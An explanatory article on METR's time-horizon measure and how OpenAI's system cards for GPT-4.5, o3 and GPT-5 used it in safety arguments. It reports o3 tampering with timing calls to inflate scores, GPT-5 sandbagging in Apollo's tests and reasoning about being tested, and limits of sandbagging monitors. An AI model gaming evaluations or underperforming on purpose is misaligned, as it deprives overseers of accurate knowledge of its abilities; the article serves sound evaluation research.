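# METR time-horizon estimates in frontier AI system cards, 2025 to 2026

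## What a METR time horizon is and what a system card is for

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Its best-known measurement is the time horizon, an estimate of how long a task an AI model can complete, measured by the working time a skilled human would need. METR expects a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

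During 2025 and 2026, some of these estimates appeared in system cards, the documents in which AI developers report safety and capability tests of a new model. OpenAI included several, while Anthropic and other developers used METR's work differently or left it out. A longer horizon can worry safety reviewers and appeal to customers, so the same figure can serve as evidence about risk or as advertising. To tell which, a reader needs some knowledge of how METR calculates the estimate and of the danger thresholds in developers' own policies.

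### From task attempts to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) argued that ordinary benchmarks saturate quickly and give no common scale for comparing a weak old model with a strong new one. They used human working time as that scale and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models, at about 50 minutes. The revised paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), adds OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Its title also adds the word "Software", which fairly narrows the claim.

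METR used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The remaining 66, which METR calls software atomic actions, are single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. METR wrote these short tasks because older models could do almost nothing else. A program scores every task, so no human judges the quality of the work.

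To get a human time for each task, METR then hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and timed them. Kwa and colleagues counted more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (an average taken on a logarithmic scale, so that one very slow run counts for less). Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks themselves.

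METR then connects each model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns their results, and tunes the set-up on a small batch of practice tasks before the real test. The 2025 paper used about eight attempts per task. METR now makes six, or roughly 1,000 runs per model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its current estimates. Staff then check the runs for reward hacking, where a model raises its score by exploiting the test instead of solving the task, and rescore those runs. The final figure can therefore depend on what they count as cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

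Each attempt ends up as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the model's successes against the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h / t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's horizon and b is the slope. The fit finds h and b separately for each model. When a task is as long as the horizon, h / t equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and the formula gives a success probability of one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If the logarithm is base 2, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b). Kwa and colleagues don't specify the base, but the choice affects only the value of b.

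METR reports the result with a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the measurement. METR resamples its data 10,000 times at three levels (families of similar tasks, tasks, and individual runs) and measures how much the estimated horizon varies. The intervals are wide. They also move together, because a suite that happens to contain easy two-hour tasks will raise every model's estimate. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend, a doubling about every seven months since 2019, than in the horizon of any particular model. A system card normally concerns one particular model, so it relies on the less certain estimate.

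The longest tasks in the original suite, now known as Time Horizon 1.0, soon became too easy. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced that suite with one of 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Figures from the two suites are not directly comparable. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable even with the larger suite.

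### GPT-5 as a worked example

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. These two values determine the whole curve. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so the slope b must satisfy b · log2(137 / 25) = ln 4, which is about 1.386. Since log2(137 / 25) is about 2.45, b is about 0.565.

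Once b is known, the formula gives a success rate for a task of any length. For a 15-minute task, the rate is about 86%. The table shows the formula's success rates for four tasks that Kwa and colleagues describe.

| Task | Human time | Success rate on GPT-5's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 90% |
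| Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 67% |
| Speed up a financial back-testing tool by writing custom code for graphics processors | 8 hours | 26% |

The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, so a model can fail tasks shorter than its horizon and finish longer ones. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours, but on this curve it would finish about a quarter of eight-hour tasks and fail about one in seven 15-minute tasks.

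These percentages are averages over many tasks of a given length, and the success rate on any one task can differ from the average. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore reflects both inconsistent results on some tasks and a split between tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. The horizon estimate is also imprecise. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 1 to 4.5 hours, as a commenter noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

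### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and METR does not publish their running times because these vary with the provider and the setup. By a long task, METR means something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

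The headline 50% horizon doesn't show how long a task a model can complete reliably either. The 80% horizon, which is closer to what an employer would want, was four to six times shorter across the models that Kwa and colleagues tested. GPT-5's ratio of about 5.5 fits that range. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of roughly half a minute, but this is an extrapolation that METR would not stand behind. METR declines to report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

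METR's time horizons reflect how long tasks take its contractors, who came to each one without prior context, much like new hires. On a small set of real code changes from METR's own projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models did about as well as would be expected from the contractors' times. At those ratios, a two-hour task on METR's scale might take someone experienced with the project about 7 to 24 minutes.

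METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and a program that can check the answer, and they involve no colleagues or clients. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. They found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. METR has found similar growth in other fields but very different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An eight-hour horizon on this suite therefore does not mean a model can do anything a person does in a working day.

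### What a system card is for

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model and what it concluded about safety. Some developers call it a model card. The developer decides what goes into it, even where it describes tests by outsiders such as METR. The launch announcement usually comes out at the same time, but it is written for customers and explains what the model does better than the last one and how to get it.

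A card mainly adds the developer's verdict on whether a model has reached a danger threshold. In its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any category the company tracks. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing such findings with each frontier release. Anthropic uses its cards in a similar way. Anthropic (2026) recalled that, in the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, it had found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that the models had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

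Journalists and customers also read system cards, and the cards include many results that no verdict depends on. A time horizon in a card is evidence about risk only when the developer uses it to support or reject a stated claim about danger, so that a different value could have changed the conclusion. Most of these claims come from the developers' policies.

### The thresholds a horizon could bear on

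The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, governed most of its launches in 2025 and 2026. AI self-improvement is one of the framework's three tracked categories, along with biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level in this category if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". The signs OpenAI gives for this are a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

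OpenAI must meet a stricter security standard at the High level, and at the Critical level it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when it assigned a new model to the Critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

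In the 14 May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it designed the policy in the spirit of a framework METR had introduced. That version has two thresholds for automated research. A model crosses AI R&D-4 if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and AI R&D-5 if it can cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". That rate is roughly the pace at which models improve through more computing power and better methods.

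Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic tied these thresholds to a length of task. It set an earlier checkpoint, which was whether a model could perform by itself "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". If a model fell short, Anthropic would consider both thresholds ruled out. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would have to start testing for the full thresholds. This is about as close as either company came to a rule that a METR figure could trigger, but Anthropic did not say how often the model had to succeed. GPT-5's success rate on METR's curve falls from about 53% at two hours to 26% at eight, and readers could disagree about whether that meets the checkpoint.

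Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and revised it several times afterwards. In the version effective 8 July 2026, the threshold for AI research is met under either of two conditions. The first is that the models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is that, for reasons that probably involve automation, AI advances in one year as far as it would in two at the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI. Replacing a whole research staff is a far higher bar than replacing one junior member, and the new wording specifies no task length. Anthropic adds that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

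### Why a horizon might inform them

To replace a research engineer, a model must complete long sequences of steps that depend on each other. An engineer might set up an experiment, find that it failed for a minor reason, fix that, misread the next result, and notice the mistake two days later. A model that loses track of its work after an hour cannot complete such a project, however well it writes each piece of code. METR does not count work that splits into independent parts as a long task, so the time horizon is at least meant to measure the right ability.

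The same reasoning applies to a second danger, rogue replication, in which a model obtains money and computers, copies itself and keeps running without human support. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR considered the time horizon in relation to both dangers. OpenAI's 2025 framework split up its earlier "Model Autonomy" category and kept thresholds only for self-improvement. Autonomous replication and long-range autonomy became research categories, for which OpenAI still wanted to develop its account of the danger and ways to measure it. OpenAI's policy therefore has no High or Critical level against which to compare a METR finding that a model is too weak to survive on its own.

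A short time horizon is much better evidence that a model cannot run a laboratory's research than a long one is that it can. A model with a short horizon fails half the time at tidy, well-specified tasks of an hour or two, so it is hard to see how it could handle research, which is longer and messier. The ways in which METR's tasks are easier than real work mostly raise the estimate, which strengthens this argument. However, a poor scaffold or too small a budget for the model would lower the estimate, so an evaluator has to rule those out before using a short horizon to rule out danger. A long horizon shows that the model can do long, tidy tasks, but leaves open whether it can do research.

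The choice between the 50% and 80% time horizons also matters. Someone arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous should use the 50% horizon, which is the longer of the two, because a system that can try again may do harm even if it fails half the time. The 80% horizon is more useful for judging whether a model is a dependable research assistant, which is closer to OpenAI's High level.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post of May 2026, proposes writing a time horizon directly into the policy. It objects that OpenAI certifies its own compliance and never defines a "generational" improvement. Under its proposal, development would halt when METR's 50% horizon passes two months, and an independent body would do the evaluation. Replacing a vague standard with a number is attractive, but the rule would need a test with much longer tasks than METR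 has. At the 167 working hours per month that Kwa and colleagues use, two months is about 334 hours, some twenty times the longest horizon METR considers its current tasks able to measure.

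## GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini: the first figures in OpenAI's system cards, early 2025

No rule of that kind existed when a time horizon first appeared in a system card, almost certainly on 27 February 2025 in OpenAI's (2025) card for GPT-4.5, its largest language model at the time. OpenAI called METR's method new and said that a forthcoming METR publication would give the details, which METR released on 19 March. METR had tested OpenAI models before, but had described the results by comparison with other models. In September 2024, for instance, it found that o1-preview did not exceed the best public model it had tested, though it could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities.

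Seven weeks after GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) published two more figures in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer. Later models have surpassed all three figures. GPT-5 passed two hours in August 2025, and METR's recent estimates reach the 16-hour limit of its tasks.

| | GPT-4.5 card | o3 and o4-mini card |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 February 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
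| Place of the figure | Section 3.4, "METR" | Section 3.9.1, "METR - Autonomous Capabilities" |
| 50% time horizon | Around 30 minutes | About 1 hour 30 minutes (o3) and 1 hour 15 minutes (o4-mini) |
| Confidence interval in the text | None | None |
| Version METR tested | An earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoints of both models |
| Length of METR's work | 7 days | 15 days |
| OpenAI's rating | Low for model autonomy | Below High for AI self-improvement |

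### A quick check on GPT-4.5

METR had seven days with a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before its release. A full evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and the card describes this one as "quick experiments". METR ran the model on its general autonomy and AI research tasks, using a scaffold tuned for OpenAI's o1.

OpenAI also shared some of its own test results and helped METR interpret them. METR's results put GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1, in line with OpenAI's. This agreement may be more useful than the horizon estimate itself. An outside evaluator with only a week can check whether the developer's numbers look right, even though it can't explore everything a model might do. METR considered such checks a promising direction for outside evaluators.

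The 30-minute estimate appears only in a figure caption. It is weak evidence of GPT-4.5's limits, because a scaffold tuned for o1 may have held the model back. It is also hard to compare with later work, because GPT-4.5 is not in METR's log of models added to its tracker. That log starts a week after the launch.

OpenAI had little need of METR's results to justify rating GPT-4.5 Low for model autonomy, a category that covered a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control, improve itself and acquire resources. OpenAI based the rating on six tests of its own. On most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research, OpenAI's web-research agent. One of the six autonomy tests used tasks that a self-sustaining model would need to master, such as setting up a server to run another language model. GPT-4.5 scored 40% on it,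 38 points below deep research.

A longer horizon that moved GPT-4.5 from Low to Medium would not have stopped the launch. Under the scorecard in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the company could release any model that scored Medium or below once its safeguards were in place. OpenAI also did not expect much danger from this model. Interconnects' newsletter article *GPT-4.5* pointed out that the original card included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which OpenAI left out of an updated version.

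### Longer horizons for o3 and o4-mini

METR had 15 days to test o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI wrote that its outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it mentions only earlier checkpoints when describing METR's work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models.

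In the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI labelled the METR passage as its own summary and linked to METR's full report. The GPT-4.5 passage has no such label and refers to METR's tasks as "our" tasks, which suggests that it keeps some of METR's own wording. METR's *Evaluation reports* page lists a separate report for each launch, dated the same day as the card and marked "Partnership". Readers could therefore consult METR's account as well as OpenAI's, although the terms on which METR worked still matter.

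METR found that o3 and o4-mini were more capable than other public models and had surpassed its projections from earlier trends. It had recently estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes, which would make o3's 1.8 times as long and o4-mini's 1.5 times. These ratios are rough at best, because OpenAI warned that METR had used an updated test suite and that the results were not directly comparable with METR's previous work. For the same reason, readers can't conclude from the two system cards that OpenAI's best horizon had tripled in seven weeks.

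In their revised paper, Kwa and colleagues put o3's time horizon at about 110 minutes, 20 minutes more than the system card's estimate. They do not explain the difference. The tested version of the model, the tasks, or both may have changed. The difference is small compared with METR's usual uncertainty, but readers can't tell this from the card's text, which gives no interval.

In both cards, OpenAI explained that it calculates 95% intervals for its own tests by resampling a model's attempts at each problem. It warned that this can understate the uncertainty, because it captures the variation between attempts but not all the variation between problems. METR also resamples the tasks, so its intervals capture more of that variation, but neither card gives them in its text.

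The 15-minute difference between o3 and o4-mini is also hard to interpret without an interval. Because METR's errors tend to be correlated across models, the ranking may be more reliable than either figure, but readers can't check this from the text.

### Cheating by o3

METR detected reward hacking by o3 in roughly 1% of all task attempts, though the rate varied a lot between tasks. OpenAI gave the example of Optimize a Kernel, one of METR's eight-hour research problems. The task is to write code that runs a calculation as fast as possible on a graphics processor, and the score depends on the measured running time. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring. One method was to replace the calls to the timing functions, so that the clock recorded almost no time and the score was implausibly high.

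METR estimated o3's time horizon at 1 hour 30 minutes, scoring successful hacks as zero. Counting them as successes would have raised the estimate, but OpenAI's summary doesn't include a figure calculated that way. The 1% average is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because false passes matter more on long tasks. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so a few extra passes on those could noticeably raise the long-task end of a model's curve.

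By a rough calculation, a 90-minute horizon implies that o3 would succeed on about 16% to 21% of eight-hour tasks, if it had the usual gap between 80% and 50% horizons that Kwa and colleagues found. On Optimize a Kernel, the five hacked runs, if counted as successes, would have given o3 a pass rate of 21% even with no legitimate successes, which matches or exceeds the expected rate for a task of that length.

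This assumes that METR caught the cheating. Kwa and colleagues describe another research problem, in which a model must build a text predictor without certain standard software components. Models sometimes used the forbidden components so indirectly that the automatic scoring could not detect it. They judged that cheating did not meaningfully affect the results in their paper, but they based this on what they had seen up to then, and it might not hold for a more inventive model.

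OpenAI also connected the cheating to sandbagging, in which a model hides its full abilities to serve some goal. Its reasoning was presumably that a model able to manipulate its score upwards could also lower it, which is worse in a safety test because a dangerous model would look weak. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but OpenAI acknowledged that the outputs would not necessarily reveal it and that reliable detection would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning.

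Both cards warn that testing a fully trained model allows outsiders to give only "limited safety assurances". They suggest testing models during development, testing for sandbagging, and accounting for known elicitation gaps, where the test set-up fails to bring out what a model can do. Testing periods of seven or 15 days shortly before a launch leave little time for any of this. METR did not consider its results a sign that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but these limits make that finding only modestly reassuring.

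### Whether the figures affected OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini one day after the new version of its Preparedness Framework took effect, so the category closest to METR's work was now AI self-improvement. OpenAI again based its rating on its own tests, which covered interview questions for research engineers, fixes to public software, code changes that OpenAI's staff had made, freelance programming jobs, and the reproduction of published AI research. A version of o3 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests scored 71% on the software fixes. The launch version scored 44% on the staff's code changes and 18% on the research papers. OpenAI concluded that the models could competently carry out well-specified coding tasks but did poorly on realistic or open-ended ones, and so probably lacked the abilities required for a High rating. OpenAI did not include METR's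 time horizon in its list of tests for this category or in the summary of its reasoning.

The omission is a little surprising, because METR's figure would have strengthened an argument in both cards. OpenAI cautioned that its interview questions take about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year, so a good interview score is weak evidence of ability on longer work. A time horizon is designed to measure how long a task a model can complete.

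It might also have shown that the interview scores overstated the models' ability even on short tasks. GPT-4.5 scored 79% on the coding questions, and o3 came close to a perfect score. Under the same assumption about the shape of the curve, GPT-4.5's 30-minute horizon implies success on about a third of one-hour tasks, and o3's 90-minute horizon implies success on just under 60%. Interview questions are neater than METR's tasks, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but differences this large would have been worth a paragraph in a section about whether the models could do an engineer's job.

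OpenAI later wrote, about GPT-5, that independent evaluations, including METR's time horizon, "supplement" the ones it runs under its own framework. That description also fits both early 2025 cards. METR's figures appeared in a separate section from the threshold decisions, and OpenAI did not say what value would have changed those decisions. None of the three figures counts as risk evidence under the test set out earlier. The GPT-4.5 figure also did little to promote the model. It was 30 minutes, and three weeks later METR published an estimate of about 50 minutes for a competitor's model.

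The METR finding most clearly relevant to future risk was that o3 had exceeded METR's projections. Kwa and colleagues later confirmed that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and suggested that progress in 2024 and early 2025 may have been faster than before. In the same system card, OpenAI reasoned from trends about biological weapons. It expected rapid improvement to continue and its models to cross the High threshold in the near future, and it was strengthening its safeguards in preparation. Its summary for AI self-improvement contains no such forecast, although METR's finding had given OpenAI a reason to make one.

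## GPT-5: the two-hour estimate and the safety argument built on it, August 2025

For o3 and o4-mini, METR had said only that its results were no sign of significant catastrophic risk. Four months later, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, METR used its time-horizon estimate as one premise in an argument that GPT-5 and its near successors are unlikely to be dangerous in three particular ways. Neither of OpenAI's earlier cards had tied a METR figure to such a claim.

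GPT-5 is a family of models with a router that picks one for each request. METR tested gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model, over three weeks. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning traces (the working notes it writes before it answers) in some tests, and supplied the key background information METR asked for. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward", mainly because of automated review of those traces and a new checklist of questions for the developer.

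### The figure and its place in the card

The METR passage is the last one under AI Self-Improvement, after six of OpenAI's own tests. It is now section 6.1.3.7. Older references list it as 5.1.3.7, probably because OpenAI inserted a new section into the card in April 2026.

OpenAI reported a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, and 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR's figure for GPT-5 is 2 hours 17 minutes, so OpenAI seems to have rounded it. Including the interval is an improvement on the two earlier cards, which gave none in their text. Its upper bound is about four times its lower bound, and o3's 90 minutes falls inside it. That overlap is weaker evidence that the two models have equal horizons than it looks, because METR's errors tend to be correlated across models.

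METR considered the estimate consistent with its long-term trend, and a rough check supports this. GPT-5 launched 113 days after o3, and its estimated horizon was 1.5 times as long. At the long-run rate that METR (2026) later gave, one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.49 in that time.

### Four conclusions and the steps behind them

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also thought the model was unlikely to be capable of strategically misleading researchers about its abilities, sabotaging AI development, or rogue replication. It concluded that these judgments held "with some margin" and would probably still hold after further development, provided the improvement was no larger than that from o3 to GPT-5.

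The argument for these conclusions has five steps:

1. Each danger requires abilities far beyond those of current models.
2. GPT-5's time horizon is about two hours, which is on trend and far short of what the dangers require.
3. Faulty tasks, strict scoring or a poor set-up did not make that estimate drastically too low.
4. GPT-5 did not deliberately underperform.
5. OpenAI knows of nothing that would overturn the result.

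METR used the time horizon to measure GPT-5's ability, and the result was in line with the trend in earlier models' horizons. The time horizon can't show how much ability a model would need to be dangerous, or whether GPT-5 performed to its full ability in the tests. For those parts of the safety argument, METR relied on judgement, the model's reasoning traces and assurances from OpenAI.

### How far two hours was from danger

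In the card, OpenAI reports METR's view that GPT-5's abilities "seem far from sufficient" for the dangers in question, but doesn't say what horizon would have been sufficient. In its full report on GPT-5, METR says it would have started to worry at a 50% horizon on the order of 40 hours, or an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. This is an important omission from the card, because its readers can't tell what estimate would have changed METR's mind.

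GPT-5 was far below both levels. Forty hours is about 17.5 times its 50% horizon, and 8 hours is about 18.5 times its 80% horizon, which METR later gave as 26 minutes. Closing either gap would take a little over four doublings. Counting from August 2025, that would last until about the start of 2028 if horizons doubled every seven months, as METR estimated, or the start of 2027 at the faster four-month rate METR also considered. Even the top of GPT-5's confidence interval was too low by a factor of almost nine.

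The gap is wide enough that the argument holds despite measurement error. Even if METR had underestimated GPT-5's horizon by a factor of five, the true value would still be far below 40 hours. The wide confidence interval therefore does little to weaken the argument, although it would be a serious problem for ranking GPT-5 against a close rival.

The 40-hour figure is the weaker point, because it is METR's judgement about how benchmark results relate to danger and no experiment produced it. METR has given reasons for expecting the required level to be high, most fully in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI coding model. METR measures a tenfold speed-up against researchers working without AI. If checking and correcting the model's code takes more than a tenth of the time those researchers would need for the whole job, the speed-up is below tenfold even if the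 model does the rest instantly. METR expected careful review to take longer than that in at least some areas. A tenfold speed-up would then require a system that does nearly all the engineering with very little supervision, whereas GPT-5 failed about half of METR's two-hour tasks.

METR also had some direct evidence that the horizon overstates practical help. In its randomised trial, published in July 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR ran the trial in early 2025, when the leading models already had horizons of about an hour. The trial covered one kind of work and used tools that are now old, but it makes a tenfold benefit look very unlikely from a model with about twice the horizon, since the earlier models gave no measurable benefit.

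METR reasoned similarly about rogue replication. A model would have to evade people trying to shut it down, and METR expected this to require reliable performance on operations much more complex than its test tasks. METR noted that AI agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had also made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

The argument is less convincing for sabotage. A model can leave a subtle flaw in an hour's work without being able to complete a week-long project, so a two-hour horizon is weaker evidence against sabotage than against replacing researchers. METR did argue that sophisticated deception would be difficult for an unreliable model, which seems fair. But when it evaluated Codex-Max three months later, METR left general sabotage inside AI companies out of its assessment. It had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage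 to cover, and thought a convincing answer might need much closer collaboration with the developer. The August conclusion about sabotage therefore looks like the least secure of the four.

The 40-hour level was also beyond what METR could measure. To find the limit of its original suite, METR later constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real model's result on each task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, even though METR had selected the luckiest results. Dropping some doubtful tasks raised the horizon to 15 hours 35 minutes. METR could therefore use its test to show that GPT-5 was far below the level of concern, but not to determine whether a later model had reached that level.

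### Whether the estimate was too low

OpenAI warns in the system card that its own tests and those of outside partners give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting, more training or longer runs might reveal more ability. A safety argument, however, needs an upper bound. METR still treats the time horizon as a rough upper bound on practical ability, because models generally do worse on real work than on METR's tidy tasks, but it has to show that its measurement is not far too low.

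METR acknowledged that GPT-5 might be close to the best score its tasks allowed. If the model's remaining failures had all come from broken tasks, the time horizon would have reflected the quality of the tasks more than the limits of the model. METR therefore reviewed the failures and found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed and that METR was confident it lacked the ability to do.

Some failures came from broken tasks, such as tasks that are ambiguous or assume a tool the model doesn't have. A commenter in the thread started by tdko gives GPT-5's horizon as 161 minutes when these spurious failures are excluded. In November, METR removed seven tasks it had identified as faulty and found that GPT-5's horizon rose by about 28%, which would bring it to roughly 175 minutes. METR warned that this procedure biases the estimate upwards, because METR looks for faults only in tasks that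 the model failed.

METR scores clear cheating as failure, and it reports that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases, so this rule probably lowered the estimate. The card doesn't give the size of the effect. As a rough guide, counting Codex-Max's cheating as success and removing the faulty tasks together almost doubled its horizon, to about 5 hours 15 minutes. Doubling GPT-5's horizon would give about four and a half hours, still less than an eighth of 40 hours.

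METR's full report also questions whether GPT-5 was allowed to produce enough text in each attempt. Its success rate had not completely levelled off as the limit increased, and it jumped more at the very end of runs than some other models' rates did, so a higher limit might have helped. However, METR's qualitative impressions of the model broadly matched the measured horizon, which is some reassurance that METR had not missed a large amount of ability.

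The estimate also covers only gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI sells a stronger setting, gpt-5-thinking-pro, that uses more computing power to run several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI also tested this setting for biological risks, where GPT-5 was near the High threshold, but the METR section includes no result for it. Leaving it out is reasonable when the estimate is so far below the level of concern, but would be harder to defend for a model with a horizon of 20 hours.

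### Whether GPT-5 was hiding its ability

None of these checks would help much if GPT-5 had failed on purpose. METR used a monitor based on o4-mini to review 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. Staff who read some of the traces found that the model sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was taking. It correctly identified a METR task by name in one run, but guessed the wrong test or organisation in others.

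The strength of the evidence from the 789 runs depends on how well the monitor detects sandbagging. METR gives no detection rate for the o4-mini monitor in the card, but it found that a later monitor based on GPT-5 caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If the o4-mini monitor was equally good and the runs were independent, finding no sandbagging in 789 runs would put the true rate below about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. Sandbagging that rare could hardly reduce a 40-hour horizon to two hours. But the calculation covers only sandbagging that GPT-5 reasons about openly in its traces, some of which were not easy to interpret.

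Apollo Research, a second outside evaluator, tests models for deception. It reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 would sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to avoid having abilities removed when this served a long-term goal. This is a reason for caution, although Apollo built its tests to provoke such behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere. They do show that the model could act on its knowledge of a test by underperforming in it. METR's case rests more on GPT-5 being unable to do this consistently, and without leaving traces, across hundreds of runs.

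METR acknowledged that its test had no rigorous countermeasures and that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined it. It thought that robustly faking the results without detection would have required an unlikely leap in the model's ability, its access to tools, or how well it hid its real reasoning in its traces. To rule out such a leap, METR sought answers from OpenAI using what it called an assurance checklist. The first two columns below come from the card, and the third describes how a false answer would affect the argument.

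| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR | If OpenAI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave GPT-5 no incentive to hide relevant information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Clean traces would prove little |
| GPT-5 was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage than existing models | Its measured abilities fitted the growth in effective training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its traces harder to monitor than METR assumed | Experience with earlier models would be a poor guide |
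| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | The two-hour estimate could be far too low |

These answers are useful, and an outsider could hardly have discovered them in three weeks. METR said the background information gave it much higher confidence than in earlier pre-release evaluations. But the answers reduce the risk of a surprise only as far as OpenAI was honest, well informed and thorough. They cover only what OpenAI knew, and they could be true even if a technique had improved performance a good deal, but not "drastically". When METR used a very similar list for Codex-Max, it said it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and had assumed they were true. The GPT-5 card doesn't describe any independent check either.

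Readers also see only part of the exchange. OpenAI had to approve what METR published. Sato, who answered readers for METR on the forum LessWrong, said METR had redacted details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report, but that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. That may well be right, but the card's entries are labeled "summarized example assertions", so readers can't check how firmly OpenAI answered or what else METR asked.

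### The margin for further development

The fourth conclusion is the most unusual, because it concerns models that did not yet exist. METR's time horizon rose from 90 minutes for o3 to 135 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of 1.5. Another step of the same size would give a horizon of about 202 minutes. If the next model's success curve had the same slope as GPT-5's, its success rate on eight-hour tasks would be about 33%, compared with about 26% for GPT-5.

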